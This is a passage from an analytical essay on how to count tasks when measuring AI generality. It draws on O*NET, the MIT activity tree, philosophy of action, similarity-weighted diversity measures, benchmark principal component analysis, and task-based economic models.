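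Matching the pairs required deciding what each verb meant. "Make" has different meanings in "make a chart" and "make customers feel welcome", while "make a chart" and "produce a chart" mean the same thing. The team had a language model choose a definition for each verb from WordNet, a dictionary-like database that also records which words are more general versions of others. The team used these links to arrange the activities into 60 family trees under three headings: acting on information, acting on physical objects, and interacting with other people or activities. Human editors then corrected the result. For example, WordNet puts typing under writing, but the editors moved it because a person can type random characters without writing anything.

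The finished tree has 39,603 entries, with 2,664 generic activities at the top and the original items at the bottom. The path from the top to an O\*NET item usually has nine levels.

The MIT team assumes that activities in the tree inherit properties from the more general activities above them, much as what is true of mammals is usually true of dogs. If AI can write, for example, it can probably write reports and emails. The assumption allows exceptions, and the team suggests that AI may be poorly suited to writing deeply personal love letters. The team also assumes the reverse, that AI is probably suited to a general activity if it is suited to most of the specific ones.

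Inheritance would make generality much easier to measure, because testers could check a sample of activities in each branch and infer the rest instead of grading a system on 16,000 things. But the team has not yet tested the assumption, and there is evidence against relying on it too heavily. One of the team's own examples is inspection. O\*NET splits inspecting equipment, shipments and operations across three of its generalized activities, and the MIT tree groups them together on the grounds that a system able to inspect one can probably inspect the others. Gao and Huang (2026), in *The atomic structure of work*, found large differences within a similar group. They sorted small steps of work into seven classes by the similarity of their wording, and one class contained steps with verbs such as "inspect", "examine" and "review". When they divided the steps more finely, this class split into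 three, with average automation ratings from 0.03 for monitoring physical equipment to 0.60 for analysing data, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are ratings and not tests of AI, but a gap that large suggests that the verb is a poor guide to whether a machine can do the work.

The MIT team also used the tree to map existing AI products. They took 13,275 software applications from the website There's An AI For That and had a language model place each one under the activity it mainly helps with. About 92% of the applications fell under 6.8% of the activities. Twenty activities, led by generating images, accounted for more than 35%. The team also mapped 20.8 million robots installed in 2024, of which 76.7% clean floors. For software and robots combined, 1.6% of activities account for over 60% of estimated market value.

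How broad AI appears in these data depends on the level of detail. At the top of the tree, software has applications under two of the three headings, and robots cover the third. Further down, one branch groups miscellaneous ways of creating information, such as creating a budget. Treated as a single entry, this branch is covered, since it contains almost a fifth of all the applications. But only 99 of its 222 atomic activities (45%) have any application.

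None of these figures measures the generality of a system. An activity may have no product because AI can't do it, because nobody would pay for it, or because nobody has thought of it. Giving each application one main activity also understates the range of the most general systems. A chatbot that helps with thousands of activities gets one place in the tree, the same as an app that removes backgrounds from photographs.

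### Whether any level is the natural one

The MIT team uses the word "atomic" but explicitly denies having found the smallest units of work, and says that people can often break work down in many different ways. Gao and Huang broke it down very differently. They took 1,961 of O\*NET's detailed activities, asked several language models to break each into small steps, and had the models vote on the results. This produced 15,817 "micro-actions", about eight per activity. A plumber's repair of a burst pipe becomes a dozen steps, from taking the call and reassuring the customer to cutting out the damaged section and collecting payment.

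The two totals, 15,989 and 15,817, are close by coincidence. The MIT team started with ten times as many items, split each into about two and merged the duplicates. Gao and Huang started with fewer, split each into eight and kept the repeats. If Gao and Huang had split O\*NET's task statements at the same rate, they would have had about 150,000 micro-actions. Each of their activities had between 5 and 13 steps, regardless of complexity. That range may reflect how long a list language models tend to write as much as how work is divided.

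Dividing work into smaller and smaller pieces eventually stops producing new kinds of work. In the 1910s the engineers Frank and Lillian Gilbreth broke manual work into about eighteen elementary motions, such as searching, grasping and holding. Almost any physical job is some sequence of these. A robot that could do each motion separately would have a perfect score on the list but might still be unable to lay a brick, because the difficulty is in putting the motions together.

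The logician Gottlob Frege explained in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884) why we can't count things until we specify a unit. If you hand someone a pile of playing cards and ask how many there are, they need to know whether you mean cards or complete packs. A number belongs to a concept, such as "card in this pile", and the concept has to determine what counts as one. Frege added that some concepts don't determine this. We can divide a red thing into parts in any number of ways and the parts are still red, so there is no definite number of red things in a room.

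It is unclear what counts as one task, because part of a task is usually also a task. Writing a report is a task, and so are writing its introduction and checking the introduction's spelling. O\*NET's task statements can be counted because half a statement is not a statement. O\*NET contains 18,838 of them, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the economy has about 18,838 tasks and that O\*NET lists them all.

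Philosophers of action have argued over a similar question, how many things a person does at once. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who moves his arm up and down, and so operates a pump, fills a house's tank with contaminated water, and poisons the people who live there. She held that he performs one action with four descriptions. Donald Davidson agreed, using the example of a man who flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. Alvin Goldman, in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), argued that these are different acts. The man turns on the light by flipping the switch, but he does not flip the switch by turning on the light. If the two were the same act, the relation should hold in both directions. Defenders of the single action reply that "by" connects two descriptions of what he did, so it does not show that he did two things.

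An economist writes a memo urging a finance minister to cut fuel tax. For Anscombe and Davidson, advising the minister and recommending a policy are one action that fits two O\*NET statements. For Goldman, they are two acts, because advising and recommending are different properties. His view gives a count, but a very high one, because the economist also advises in writing, advises a minister and advises before lunch, and each of these is a further act.

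Neither side gives us a measure of generality, because both count particular things that somebody did at a particular time, while generality concerns the kinds of things a system can do. Even if everyone agreed that the memo was a single action, that wouldn't settle whether some other economist, or some AI system, could advise well and recommend badly. We can still take a useful warning from the one-action view. If a single piece of work can fit many descriptions, the number of descriptions it fits is no evidence of variety.

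### Three rules for where a task ends

Even if no level of detail is natural, a rule for dividing work into tasks might be good enough for measuring generality. Three rules seem plausible: a task ends where the worker can hand over the output, where another worker could take over, or where the work starts to need a different skill. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model that bears on all three. In the model, only small "steps" are given and firms decide how to group them into tasks, whereas most economists who study automation take the list of tasks as given.

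Demirer and colleagues give the example of a data scientist whose work has five steps: defining a business question, finding data, building an analysis, drafting a report and presenting the findings. If a person does every step, the job has five tasks. Now suppose AI finds the data, does the analysis and drafts the report, and the data scientist checks only the draft. Those three steps become one task, which they call a chain, and the job has three tasks. A firm may include a step in the chain even if a person would do it better, because giving it to a person would interrupt the chain and add another round of checking. They found signs of this in practice. Similar steps occur in different workflows, and AI was more likely to do a given step where it also did the steps next to it.

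The most practical rule is to end a task when the worker hands over the output. A tester can grade a dataset or a draft report, and the economist's memo counts as one task because it is one output. The rule works less well for jobs such as guarding a building or sitting with a dying patient, which produce nothing to hand over. It also sets no minimum size for a task, since a worker can hand over half a draft or one paragraph. We could count only outputs that people actually hand over, but then the count would depend on how a firm is organised. If AI became good enough to chain the middle steps of the data scientist's job, the job would shrink from five tasks to three, so more capable AI would leave fewer tasks to count.

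A rule based on whether another worker could take over limits how finely work can be divided, which the first rule does not. In the model by Demirer and colleagues, a firm that divides a job in two pays for the hand-off, while a firm that keeps it whole pays one person enough to have all the necessary skills. So nobody would divide the spell-checking of an introduction between two people. But these costs vary between firms and change over time. A large company may employ separate people to find data and to analyse it, while in a company of three, explaining the work to someone else would take longer than doing it. The rule also puts a boundary at a shift change, when one nurse takes over from another, even though the kind of work stays the same.

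AI systems make the rule even harder to apply. One copy of a model can pass its entire working record to another copy at almost any point, with very little effort. If an AI can take over the work, the difficulty of handing it over, which stopped us from splitting tasks forever, nearly disappears. If a human has to take over, we are measuring AI by the limits of human communication, the problem Epoch AI noticed with the memos that researchers write for one another.

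Ending a task where a different skill begins best fits the purpose of measuring generality. Under this rule, the splitting trick at the start of this section doesn't raise the count, because five parts that need the same skill are one task. The nurses' two shifts would also be one task, but the data scientist's analysis would be separate from the presentation to the client. Choosing a method for evaluating a data warehouse would be separate from choosing one for identifying pairs of chromosomes, although the MIT tree puts both under "Select method".

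Skills, like tasks, can be divided at different levels of detail. Coelli and Borland count 35 skills in O\*NET, along with 52 abilities and 33 areas of knowledge, while the EU's ESCO database has almost 14,000 skills. Splitting "statistics" into 200 skills can raise a statistician's score, just as splitting tasks can. The rule therefore needs a further condition, such as counting two skills as separate only if some workers have one and lack the other. Researchers can check this, but the answer depends on whose abilities they check. People who can write a polished research report can also be expected to cite books that exist, so the two abilities look like one skill. Early language models could write the polished report but invented some of the books, so including them in the check would separate the two skills.

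## When two listed tasks are really one

A list can count the same thing more than once even if it divides all work equally finely. Two entries may have the same wording, describe the same work in different words, or describe different work that requires the same ability.

### Copies, near-synonyms and shared abilities

Exact copies are the easiest duplicates to find. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) reports that 2.26% of O\*NET's unique task texts, roughly 400, appear under more than one occupation. Deleting the copies would probably shorten the list only slightly. It would also remove some real differences, because "train new staff" would mean different work in a bakery than in an operating theatre. Mouchel and colleagues had AI models rate each task separately for each occupation it appears under, and gave the models facts about the workplace, such as how far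 workers are responsible for other people's safety.

Near-synonyms are much more common. For example, a facilities manager who plans budgets and a hotel manager who prepares them do much the same thing. More than 60% of the verb-object pairs that the MIT team extracted from O\*NET were repeats, though partly because the team included the broader activities as well as the task statements.

Tasks that share an ability are harder to deal with. Translating a lease and summarising a witness statement are different tasks for different customers, yet a system with a good command of language might do both. It isn't clear that a measure of generality should treat this as overlap. If one ability were enough for every task in the economy, merging tasks that share an ability would give the most general system possible a score of one. Merging by ability changes what we are counting, from the tasks a system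 can do to the abilities it uses to do them, whereas merging copies and near-synonyms corrects the list.

### Finding overlaps by wording, transfer and shared success

The easiest way to look for overlaps is to compare wording. An embedding program turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual similarity score is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. O\*NET's 18,838 statements make about 177 million pairs, which an ordinary computer can compare.

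Embeddings catch many near-synonyms, but they compare descriptions of tasks and not the work itself. They would probably put "install windows" close to "remove windows", and they don't measure how hard either job is. Evidence from programming suggests that a shared subject is a poor guide to whether the same systems will succeed at two tasks. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) examined 153 models' results on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks. The overlap between two tasks in the code libraries they used (collections of ready-made functions) was almost uncorrelated (0.06) with whether the same models passed both. Library overlap and differences in difficulty and solution length together explained only 10.6% of the variation. The study compared libraries and not wording, but an embedding of a programming task would pick up much the same information.

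A second method looks for transfer, where learning one task improves performance on another. We could train a system to draft leases and check whether its wills get better. This is more direct evidence of a shared ability than wording is, but it has several problems:

- The result depends on where the system starts. If it is already excellent at wills, it can't improve, and the two tasks will look unrelated.
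- Transfer can be stronger in one direction. Learning to write full reports may help with summaries more than summaries help with reports.
- Testing every pair of O\*NET statements in both directions would take about 355 million experiments, each with its own training.
- Learning one task can make a system worse at another. Sha and Zhao cite work by Fu and co-authors (2025), who found that training models on long chains of reasoning improved their formal reasoning but made them worse at following instructions. A similarity scale from 0 to 1 has no place for this.

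The third method is to give both tasks to many AI systems and see whether the same ones succeed. Sha and Zhao did this for the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests how well models operate other software. They grouped its 20 categories by the results of 109 models and found only seven groups. Simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript fell into one group, with correlations of up to 0.84.

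Checking whether the same systems succeed at both tasks is attractive because the data often exist already. But Sha and Zhao warn that when results on two tasks are correlated, the tasks may test either one ability or two abilities that today's models happen to have together. The method also can't compare a task with others if every system passes it or every system fails it.

### The effective number of tasks

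Each method gives a similarity score for every pair of tasks, and we need to turn those scores into a count. Ecologists have had the same problem with species. The usual measures of biodiversity give six species of barnacle the same score as six very different species. *Measuring diversity* (Leinster and Cobbold, 2012) proposed a family of measures that take similarity into account. These measures give an effective number of species, so a community with a diversity of 18.2 is slightly more diverse than one with 18 equally common species that have nothing in common.

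The same formulas work for tasks. Give each task a weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1, and give each pair a similarity $Z_{ij}$ between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical). For each task, add up the weights of all tasks on the list, each multiplied by its similarity to that task:

$$(Zw)_i = \sum_j Z_{ij} w_j.$$

Leinster and Cobbold call this the ordinariness of an entry. It is high when much of the list resembles that entry. The effective number is 1 divided by the average ordinariness:

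$$D_2 = \frac{1}{\sum_{i,j} w_i Z_{ij} w_j}.$$

Suppose a list has four equally weighted tasks: advising on economic policy, recommending economic policies, presenting those recommendations at a hearing, and welding a pipe. The first three are 0.9 similar to each other and unrelated to welding. There are 16 ordered pairs, counting each task paired with itself. The four tasks paired with themselves contribute 4, the six pairs among the economic tasks contribute 6 × 0.9 = 5.4, and the pairs of welding with another task contribute nothing. The average similarity is 9.4/16 = 0.5875, so the effective number of tasks is 1/0.5875, or about 1.7.

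The effective number is below two, even though welding and economic advice are plainly different, because the economic tasks have three quarters of the weight. If the economic tasks were exact copies of one another, the effective number would be 1/0.625 = 1.6, the same as for a list of two tasks with weights of 3/4 and 1/4.

Exact copies add nothing to the effective number, because merging identical entries and adding their weights leaves it unchanged. Two unrelated tasks with equal weights count as 2, and the list still counts as 2 if one of them appears three times with a third of its weight on each copy. Near-copies add very little, which helps against the splitting described in the previous section. In Leinster and Cobbold's example, three species make up 10%, 30% and 60% of a community, and biologists then reclassify the largest as two species of 30% each. One measure in the family,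 which depends only on the most dominant species, jumps from 1.67 to 3.33 if the two new species have nothing in common, but rises only to 1.75 if their similarity is 0.9.

The formula above is for order 2. For other orders, Leinster and Cobbold use

$$D_q = \left(\sum_i w_i \, (Zw)_i^{\,q-1}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-q}},$$

where a lower $q$ gives more influence to rare and unusual entries. At order 0, the four tasks count as 2.07, which is closer to the intuitive answer of two kinds of work and a little extra.

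Machine-learning researchers often use a related measure called the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, introduced to measure the variety in a set of items such as images or molecules. They put the similarity scores of $n$ items in a table, divide it by $n$, and calculate its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which are $n$ numbers that add up to 1. The score is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right).$$

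If all $n$ items are unrelated, every eigenvalue is $1/n$ and the score is $n$. If all are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. For the four tasks, the eigenvalues are 0.7, 0.25, 0.025 and 0.025, and the score is 2.18. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2023) extends the score to other orders.

Leinster and Cobbold's measure and the Vendi score can give different counts for the same list. For example, a list might contain inspecting equipment, inspecting data, repairing equipment and repairing data. If two tasks are 0.5 similar when they share a verb or an object, Leinster and Cobbold's measure gives 2 at every order. It also gives 2 when the list has only inspecting equipment and repairing data, each entered twice. The Vendi score gives 2.83 for the four different tasks and 2 for the repeated pair. Friedman and Dieng designed it to pick up this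 kind of difference, and it seems the better choice for a list of tasks made from verbs and objects.

Neither measure is ready to use on an AI system. Suppose one system can do only the advising and the welding, and another can do all four tasks in the earlier example. If we weight the tasks each system can do equally, the effective number at order 2 is 2 for the first system and 1.7 for the second. The more capable system scores lower because its extra economic tasks reduce the weight on welding.

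*Entropy and Diversity* (Leinster, 2020) suggests a fix. For any set of species, some choice of weights maximizes diversity at every order at once. With these weights, welding gets about 48% of the total and the economic tasks share the rest. The second system then scores 2.07 and the first still scores 2. Learning a new task can never lower this maximum, because the new task can always have a weight of zero. The drawback is that the weights no longer reflect how much anyone pays for a task or how many people do it, though that may be an advantage for measuring variety.

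### Does the similarity table already contain the answer?

One objection to these formulas is that the count depends on the similarity we choose. For two tasks with equal weights and a similarity of $s$, the order-2 formula becomes $2/(1+s)$. If we think advising and recommending should count as one and a half tasks, we can set $s$ to 1/3 to get that result. As Leinster points out, choosing how similar two species are is equivalent to choosing how many they effectively count as. Leaving similarity out doesn't avoid the choice, because it sets $s$ to zero and counts the tasks as two.

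The table below gives the effective number of the four tasks for different similarities among the three economic ones.

| Similarity | Order 0 | Order 2 | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.36 |
| 0.9 | 2.07 | 1.70 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.75 |

The same thing happens with real data. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) measured the variety among 73 website designs. Comparing full pages gave an order-2 Vendi score of 12.0, and comparing only a shallow crop of each page gave 16.3. Sorting the sites into six types, with each site that fitted none of them counted as its own type, gave 8.0 at order 1 and 6.0 at order 2. So the same sites count as anywhere from 6 to 16 designs, depending on the method.

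Different similarity scores can also reverse a comparison. Leinster and Cobbold compared butterflies caught in the canopy and the understorey of a rainforest in Ecuador. When they treated all species as unrelated, the canopy was at least as diverse as the understorey at every order. They then set the similarity of species in the same genus to 0.5, which they admit is arbitrary, and the understorey became more diverse from about order 1 upwards because 72% of the canopy butterflies belonged to a single genus.

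In the 1960s, Satosi Watanabe gave the objection a mathematical form with his "ugly duckling" theorem. It shows that we can't avoid choosing similarity scores by counting shared properties, if any group of objects counts as a property. In a world of $n$ objects, a property that two given objects share is a group that includes both. Each of the other $n-2$ objects can be in the group or out of it, so any two objects share $2^{n-2}$ properties. Any two of our four tasks therefore share four properties, and advising has as much in common with welding as with recommending. The name comes from Hans Christian Andersen's story, because by this count the duckling resembles any swan as much as one swan resembles another.

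The theorem depends on counting every property equally, including absurd ones such as "is either advising or welding". It no longer applies if we give some properties more weight. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) proposes weighting each property by the length of a computer program that generates the group, so that simpler properties count for more. But which properties are simple depends partly on the programming language, so this weighting is not fully neutral. In a language with a one-word command for "advising or welding", that property would be simple too.

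Nelson Goodman's "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972) makes a similar argument without the mathematics. It argues that saying two things are similar tells us almost nothing until we say in what respect. At an airport, a bystander may compare suitcases by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner and destination, and there is no further fact about which suitcases are most alike.

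The best reply to Goodman is that a purpose can settle which respect matters when we compare things. If the suitcases have to be loaded so that the plane balances, weight matters, and anyone with a scale can check which ones are alike. The psychologist Amos Tversky showed in 1977 that similarity can be precise and still depend on context. In his model, similarity rises with the features two things share and falls with the features only one of them has, and how much each feature counts can change with the situation.

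Leinster and Cobbold accept that diversity is subjective in this sense and consider it an advantage. Their example is strains of *Plasmodium*, the parasite that causes malaria. Any two strains look nearly identical when compared across the whole genome. But a researcher who wants to know how differently the immune system will respond to them should compare only the genes that affect that response, which differ much more between strains.

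We can decide whether two tasks are really one by asking what the count is for, if the purpose is specific enough. "Measuring generality" is too vague, because people who disagree about whether advising and recommending are one task also disagree about what generality is. A company deciding which staff to retrain might count work on a lease and work on a witness statement as two tasks, since different employees handle them. A tester who can't grade a system on all 19,000 O\*NET task statements wants to avoid tests whose results are predictable from other tests. For the tester, two tasks are similar if a system's performance on one predicts its performance on the other. Researchers have measured this with benchmarks.

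### How few dimensions explain benchmark scores

The usual method is principal component analysis (PCA). Researchers put the scores in a table with a row for each AI system and a column for each benchmark. PCA finds the weighted combination of columns, called a component, that captures as much of the variation between systems as possible, then the next best combination that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. If the first component captures nearly all the variation, the systems differ mainly in being better or worse overall. Factor analysis is similar but assumes that a few hidden abilities, plus some measurement error, produce the scores.

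*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests using principal component analysis (PCA) to apply the EU AI Act. The Act has stricter rules for models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The report summarises earlier work that found very few dimensions in models' scores. In one study, by Ruan and co-authors, three components explained 97% of the variation. Factor analyses by other researchers found between one and three dominant factors.

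For their own example, Hobbhahn and colleagues ran 33 models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects), GPQA-diamond (very hard science questions), MATH-level-5 (difficult mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The first three components explained 69%, 18% and 6% of the variation. If we apply the order-2 formula to these shares, the four benchmarks have about 1.9 effective dimensions. The first component gives each model a score:

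$$2.60 \times \text{MMLU-Pro} + 3.27 \times \text{GPQA} + 2.30 \times \text{MATH} + 1.98 \times \text{HumanEval} - 5.25,$$

where each benchmark result is a fraction between 0 and 1. As an illustration, they set the threshold at the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 0.99. To save money, a model would first have to reach 65% on MMLU-Pro, then 40% on GPQA and 45% on MATH, before its developer had to run the remaining benchmarks.

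The four benchmarks have almost equal weights, between 23% and 26%, after adjusting for how widely scores vary on each. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore expect a simple average to give similar results. The ranking of models also changed little when they removed any one benchmark. The new ranking agreed with the old one at 0.91 or higher, where 1 means an identical order.

The data are rough. They list Llama 2 7B, a small and early model, at 73% on the mathematics problems and GPT-4o at 48%. DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, came third from bottom because it kept running out of space before giving an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the exercise a proof of concept with many known failures. Errors like these probably make the first component look less dominant than it is, because they add differences unrelated to ability.

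The score is not a measure of generality, and the report doesn't present it as one. A model that got everything right on the first three benchmarks but couldn't write any code would score 2.92, far above the threshold, and would pass all the preliminary checks. High scores in some areas can make up for having no ability in another, while a count of tasks would at least show the gap.

Sha and Zhao found even fewer dimensions in a much larger sample. They used the Open LLM Leaderboard, on which the company Hugging Face published six benchmark scores for each of 4,576 models. They calculated the number of dimensions as

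$$\frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the share of the variation that component $i$ explains. This is the order-2 effective number again, applied to components instead of tasks. The result was 1.7 out of a possible six. Two of the benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and a collection of reasoning problems called BIG-Bench Hard, ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the number of dimensions by less than 0.02. Removing IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, changed it by 0.30, the most of any benchmark.

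The scores on MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, which include biology, chemistry and economics, amounted to only 1.1 dimensions. This helps a tester with a limited budget, because the score in one subject largely predicts the others. But it would be strange to count chemistry and economics as one task, because economists often can't do chemistry, and an employer who needs a chemist can't hire an economist who can't do the work.

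### Why the number depends on the systems tested

If we test ten language models of different sizes, trained in similar ways, on playing chess and translating French, the larger ones will probably be better at both, and PCA will find one dimension. If we then add several chess engines that can't translate and several translation programs that can't play chess, PCA will find two dimensions, though neither task has changed. The number of dimensions describes how the tested systems differ, which depends on how people built them as well as on the tasks.

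Model size appears to be a large part of the explanation. Kearns's Oxford thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found that the dominant factor in Open LLM Leaderboard results mostly stood in for model size. Human intelligence tests also tend to produce one dominant factor, but people, unlike AI models, are not built in different sizes by the same method. Kearns's alternative statistical model, in which size influences several abilities and those abilities influence the scores, removed the dominant factor, fitted the data better, and predicted results on unseen benchmarks more accurately.

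The correlation between two benchmarks can even change sign depending on which models are sampled. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of about 0.5 between scores in mathematics and scores on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard. Among 188 better-known models, the correlation was −0.64. A tester could conclude from the full leaderboard that the two benchmarks partly overlap, or from the better-known models that progress on one comes at the expense of the other.

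The number of dimensions also can't exceed the number of systems tested. Sha and Zhao found 29 dimensions in BigCodeBench with all 153 models, but only 7 with ten models. Even 29 is too high, because pass-or-fail results inflate the figure. Only about eight dimensions stood out from chance, and only two or three reappeared reliably when they split the models into halves. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found that one component explained 95.25% of the variation across 23 cybersecurity tasks, or about 1.1 effective dimensions. The study used only ten models, and a more varied group might have shown that the tasks measure more than one ability.

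Sha and Zhao also sorted the leaderboard's models by overall score and calculated the number of dimensions for 500 models at a time. The number fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 among fairly strong ones, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. They suggest that some top developers concentrated on reasoning and others on knowledge or following instructions. If so, a change in one company's training methods could change how many tasks a list appears to contain.

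The method fails for the most general systems. If every system tested could do every task on a list, their results would not differ and PCA would find no dimensions, even though each system would be as general as the list could show.

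## What task-based economics adds

Economists have built models out of tasks since the 1990s. To do this, they need to know each task's cost share, but not how many tasks there are. The shares of a task's parts add up to the share of the whole, so weighting tasks by cost share may solve part of the problem that counting creates.

### How the models work

Older growth models treated the whole economy as one process that turns capital and labour into output. In the best-known version, which goes back to Robert Solow's work in 1956, capital and labour each get a fixed share of income. That assumption became a problem when labour's share fell across advanced economies from the 1980s, as del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues recount in *AI and jobs* (2025). A more flexible version lets the shares change depending on how easily firms can swap workers for machines, but it doesn't show which work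 the machines take over.

David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane addressed that question in "The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" (2003). They separated routine tasks, which follow rules a programmer can write down, from non-routine ones, such as persuading a customer or driving a truck through traffic. They argued that computers replace people in routine work and make people more productive in non-routine problem-solving. Using the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, O\*NET's predecessor, they found that the faster an industry adopted computers, the more labour it moved out of routine tasks. Almost half of the resulting rise in demand for graduates came from task changes within occupations whose names stayed the same.

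In 2011, Daron Acemoglu and Autor replaced these few categories with a continuum. In their model, each point on a line from 0 to 1 is a task, and producing anything takes all of them. They ordered the tasks so that skilled workers' advantage grows along the line. Competition divides the line into stretches, one for each skill group. Machines can take over a stretch in the middle, as they did with much clerical and factory work.

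Firms give each task to whichever can do it at lower cost, a worker or a machine. Suppose a machine makes two units an hour and costs $30 an hour to run, while a worker makes one unit an hour for $10. The machine is twice as productive, but a unit costs $15 by machine and $10 by hand, so the firm uses the worker. If the wage rises to $20, the firm switches to the machine. The machine's abilities are the same in both cases, so the number of tasks that firms have automated is a poor measure of what machines can do.

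From 2018, Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed versions in which the boundary between machines and workers moves. Better machines replace workers in some tasks, which reduces demand for labour, but they also make output cheaper, which raises demand for labour in the remaining tasks. New tasks also appear at the far end of the line, where people have the advantage. If new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones, labour's share of income can stay steady. The 2018 version assumes that each new task replaces the oldest one, so the line always has a length of 1 and the number of tasks stays the same however much the economy changes.

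### Where the task boundaries come from

These models represent tasks as points on a line, which has no separate units to count. The share of tasks that machines do is the length of their part of the line, and nothing determines how long bookkeeping's part should be. An economist could double the length of that part, adjust the productivity figures to match, and get the same wages, prices and output with a different share of tasks automated.

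Autor discussed the gap between the models and the data in "The 'Task Approach' to Labor Markets", a 2013 overview. He defined a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a worker's capability to perform tasks. His definition of a task doesn't set the size of the unit. He warned that researchers were choosing among O\*NET's hundreds of rating scales and building their own task categories, and he favoured reusing existing measures. Shared measures make studies easier to compare, but they don't show where one task ends and the next begins.

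Economists also disagree about what makes a task new. Acemoglu and Restrepo treat new tasks as a main source of work for people. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, keep the set of tasks fixed. Each of their tasks is something people have always done, such as tilling the soil, and only the procedure changes, from manual labour to an ox and plough to a tractor with GPS. They chose this partly because every task in their model is essential, so a new task could hold production back and lower output. They acknowledge that people have not always repaired computers or entered data into spreadsheets. Entering data into a spreadsheet would be a new task for Acemoglu and Restrepo, but for Jones and Tonetti it would be a new procedure for something like keeping accounts. A measure of generality that used economic theory to identify new tasks would therefore give different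 results depending on the model.

To apply the models to data, somebody still has to draw the boundaries between tasks. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, which tasks American industries had automated in each period. They call this their "heroic measurement". Demirer and colleagues come closest to explaining the boundaries, because firms in their model group steps of work into tasks, but the model takes the steps as given.

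### Cost shares as weights

In 1978, the economist Charles Hulten proved a theorem about how an improvement in one part of an economy affects the whole. If a producer's sales equal 4% of gross domestic product (GDP) and it becomes 1% more productive, the whole economy becomes 0.04% more productive. For many producers at once,

$$d\log \text{TFP} = \sum_i \lambda_i \, d\log A_i,$$

where TFP is total factor productivity, or output per unit of all inputs combined, $A_i$ is the productivity of producer $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is its sales as a share of GDP.

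Baqaee (2025), in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, calls the result deceptively simple. For a small change in a competitive economy, only the sales share matters. The answer does not depend on supply chains, on how easily buyers can find substitutes or on how quickly workers can change jobs. This is because firms have already arranged their resources about as well as they can, so rearranging them after a tiny change gains almost nothing, and prices already measure what a little more of each good is worth.

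Sales shares add up to more than 100%, because the value of steel counts when the mill sells it and again in the price of a car. A task's cost share leaves out purchased materials, so the shares of all tasks add up to 1. For tasks, the theorem becomes

$$\text{saving} \approx \sum_i s_i c_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the cost share of task $i$ and $c_i$ is the proportion by which its cost falls.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used this approach to estimate AI's effect on American productivity over ten years. He started from exposure ratings in which about 20% of tasks by value were within AI's reach. He took 23% of those to be worth automating within the decade, which left 4.6%, and estimated that AI would cut the total cost of these tasks by an average of 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the ten years. The estimate is out of date because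 the cost savings came from experiments with early chatbots. It is also sensitive to its inputs. According to Jones and Tonetti, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times as much.

Cost shares help measure generality because splitting a task doesn't change its total share. Suppose an office has two tasks, drafting documents (30% of its costs) and meeting clients (70%). AI halves the cost of drafting, which saves 15% of total costs. Now split drafting into research, writing and checking, at 10% each. If AI halves the cost of each, the saving is still 15%. But a plain count of the tasks that AI makes at least 50% cheaper rises from one of two to three of four.

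Splitting a task into parts doesn't change the total saving, even if AI helps some parts more than others. Suppose drafting takes 30% of an office's costs, with 15% for research, 10% for writing and 5% for checking. If AI cuts these by 80%, 30% and nothing, it saves 12%, 3% and 0% of the office's costs. The total is 15%, the same as if AI halved the cost of drafting as a whole. But the split does change the share of costs AI covers if a task counts only when AI cuts its cost by at least half. Drafting as a whole meets this threshold, so AI covers 30% of costs. When drafting is split, only research meets it, and AI covers 15%.

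| Version of the list | Tasks made at least 50% cheaper | Cost share of those tasks | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting as one task | 1 of 2 | 30% | 15% |
| Drafting split, equal savings | 3 of 4 | 30% | 15% |
| Drafting split, unequal savings | 1 of 4 | 15% | 15% |

Weighting tasks by their share of costs keeps the weights consistent when someone splits or merges tasks, but the result can still change if each task is judged only as a pass or a fail. Only the total saving stays the same however the tasks are divided, so a tester would have to measure how much each task improved.

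### How concentrated work is

O\*NET doesn't record how long workers spend on each task, so researchers have to estimate cost shares. Bouquet and Sheffi converted its frequency ratings into occurrences per year, from 1 for the rarest category to 260 for daily and 2,080 for hourly or more, with 0 for workers who don't do the task. They calculated a task's share of a job by dividing its average number of occurrences by the total for all tasks in that job.

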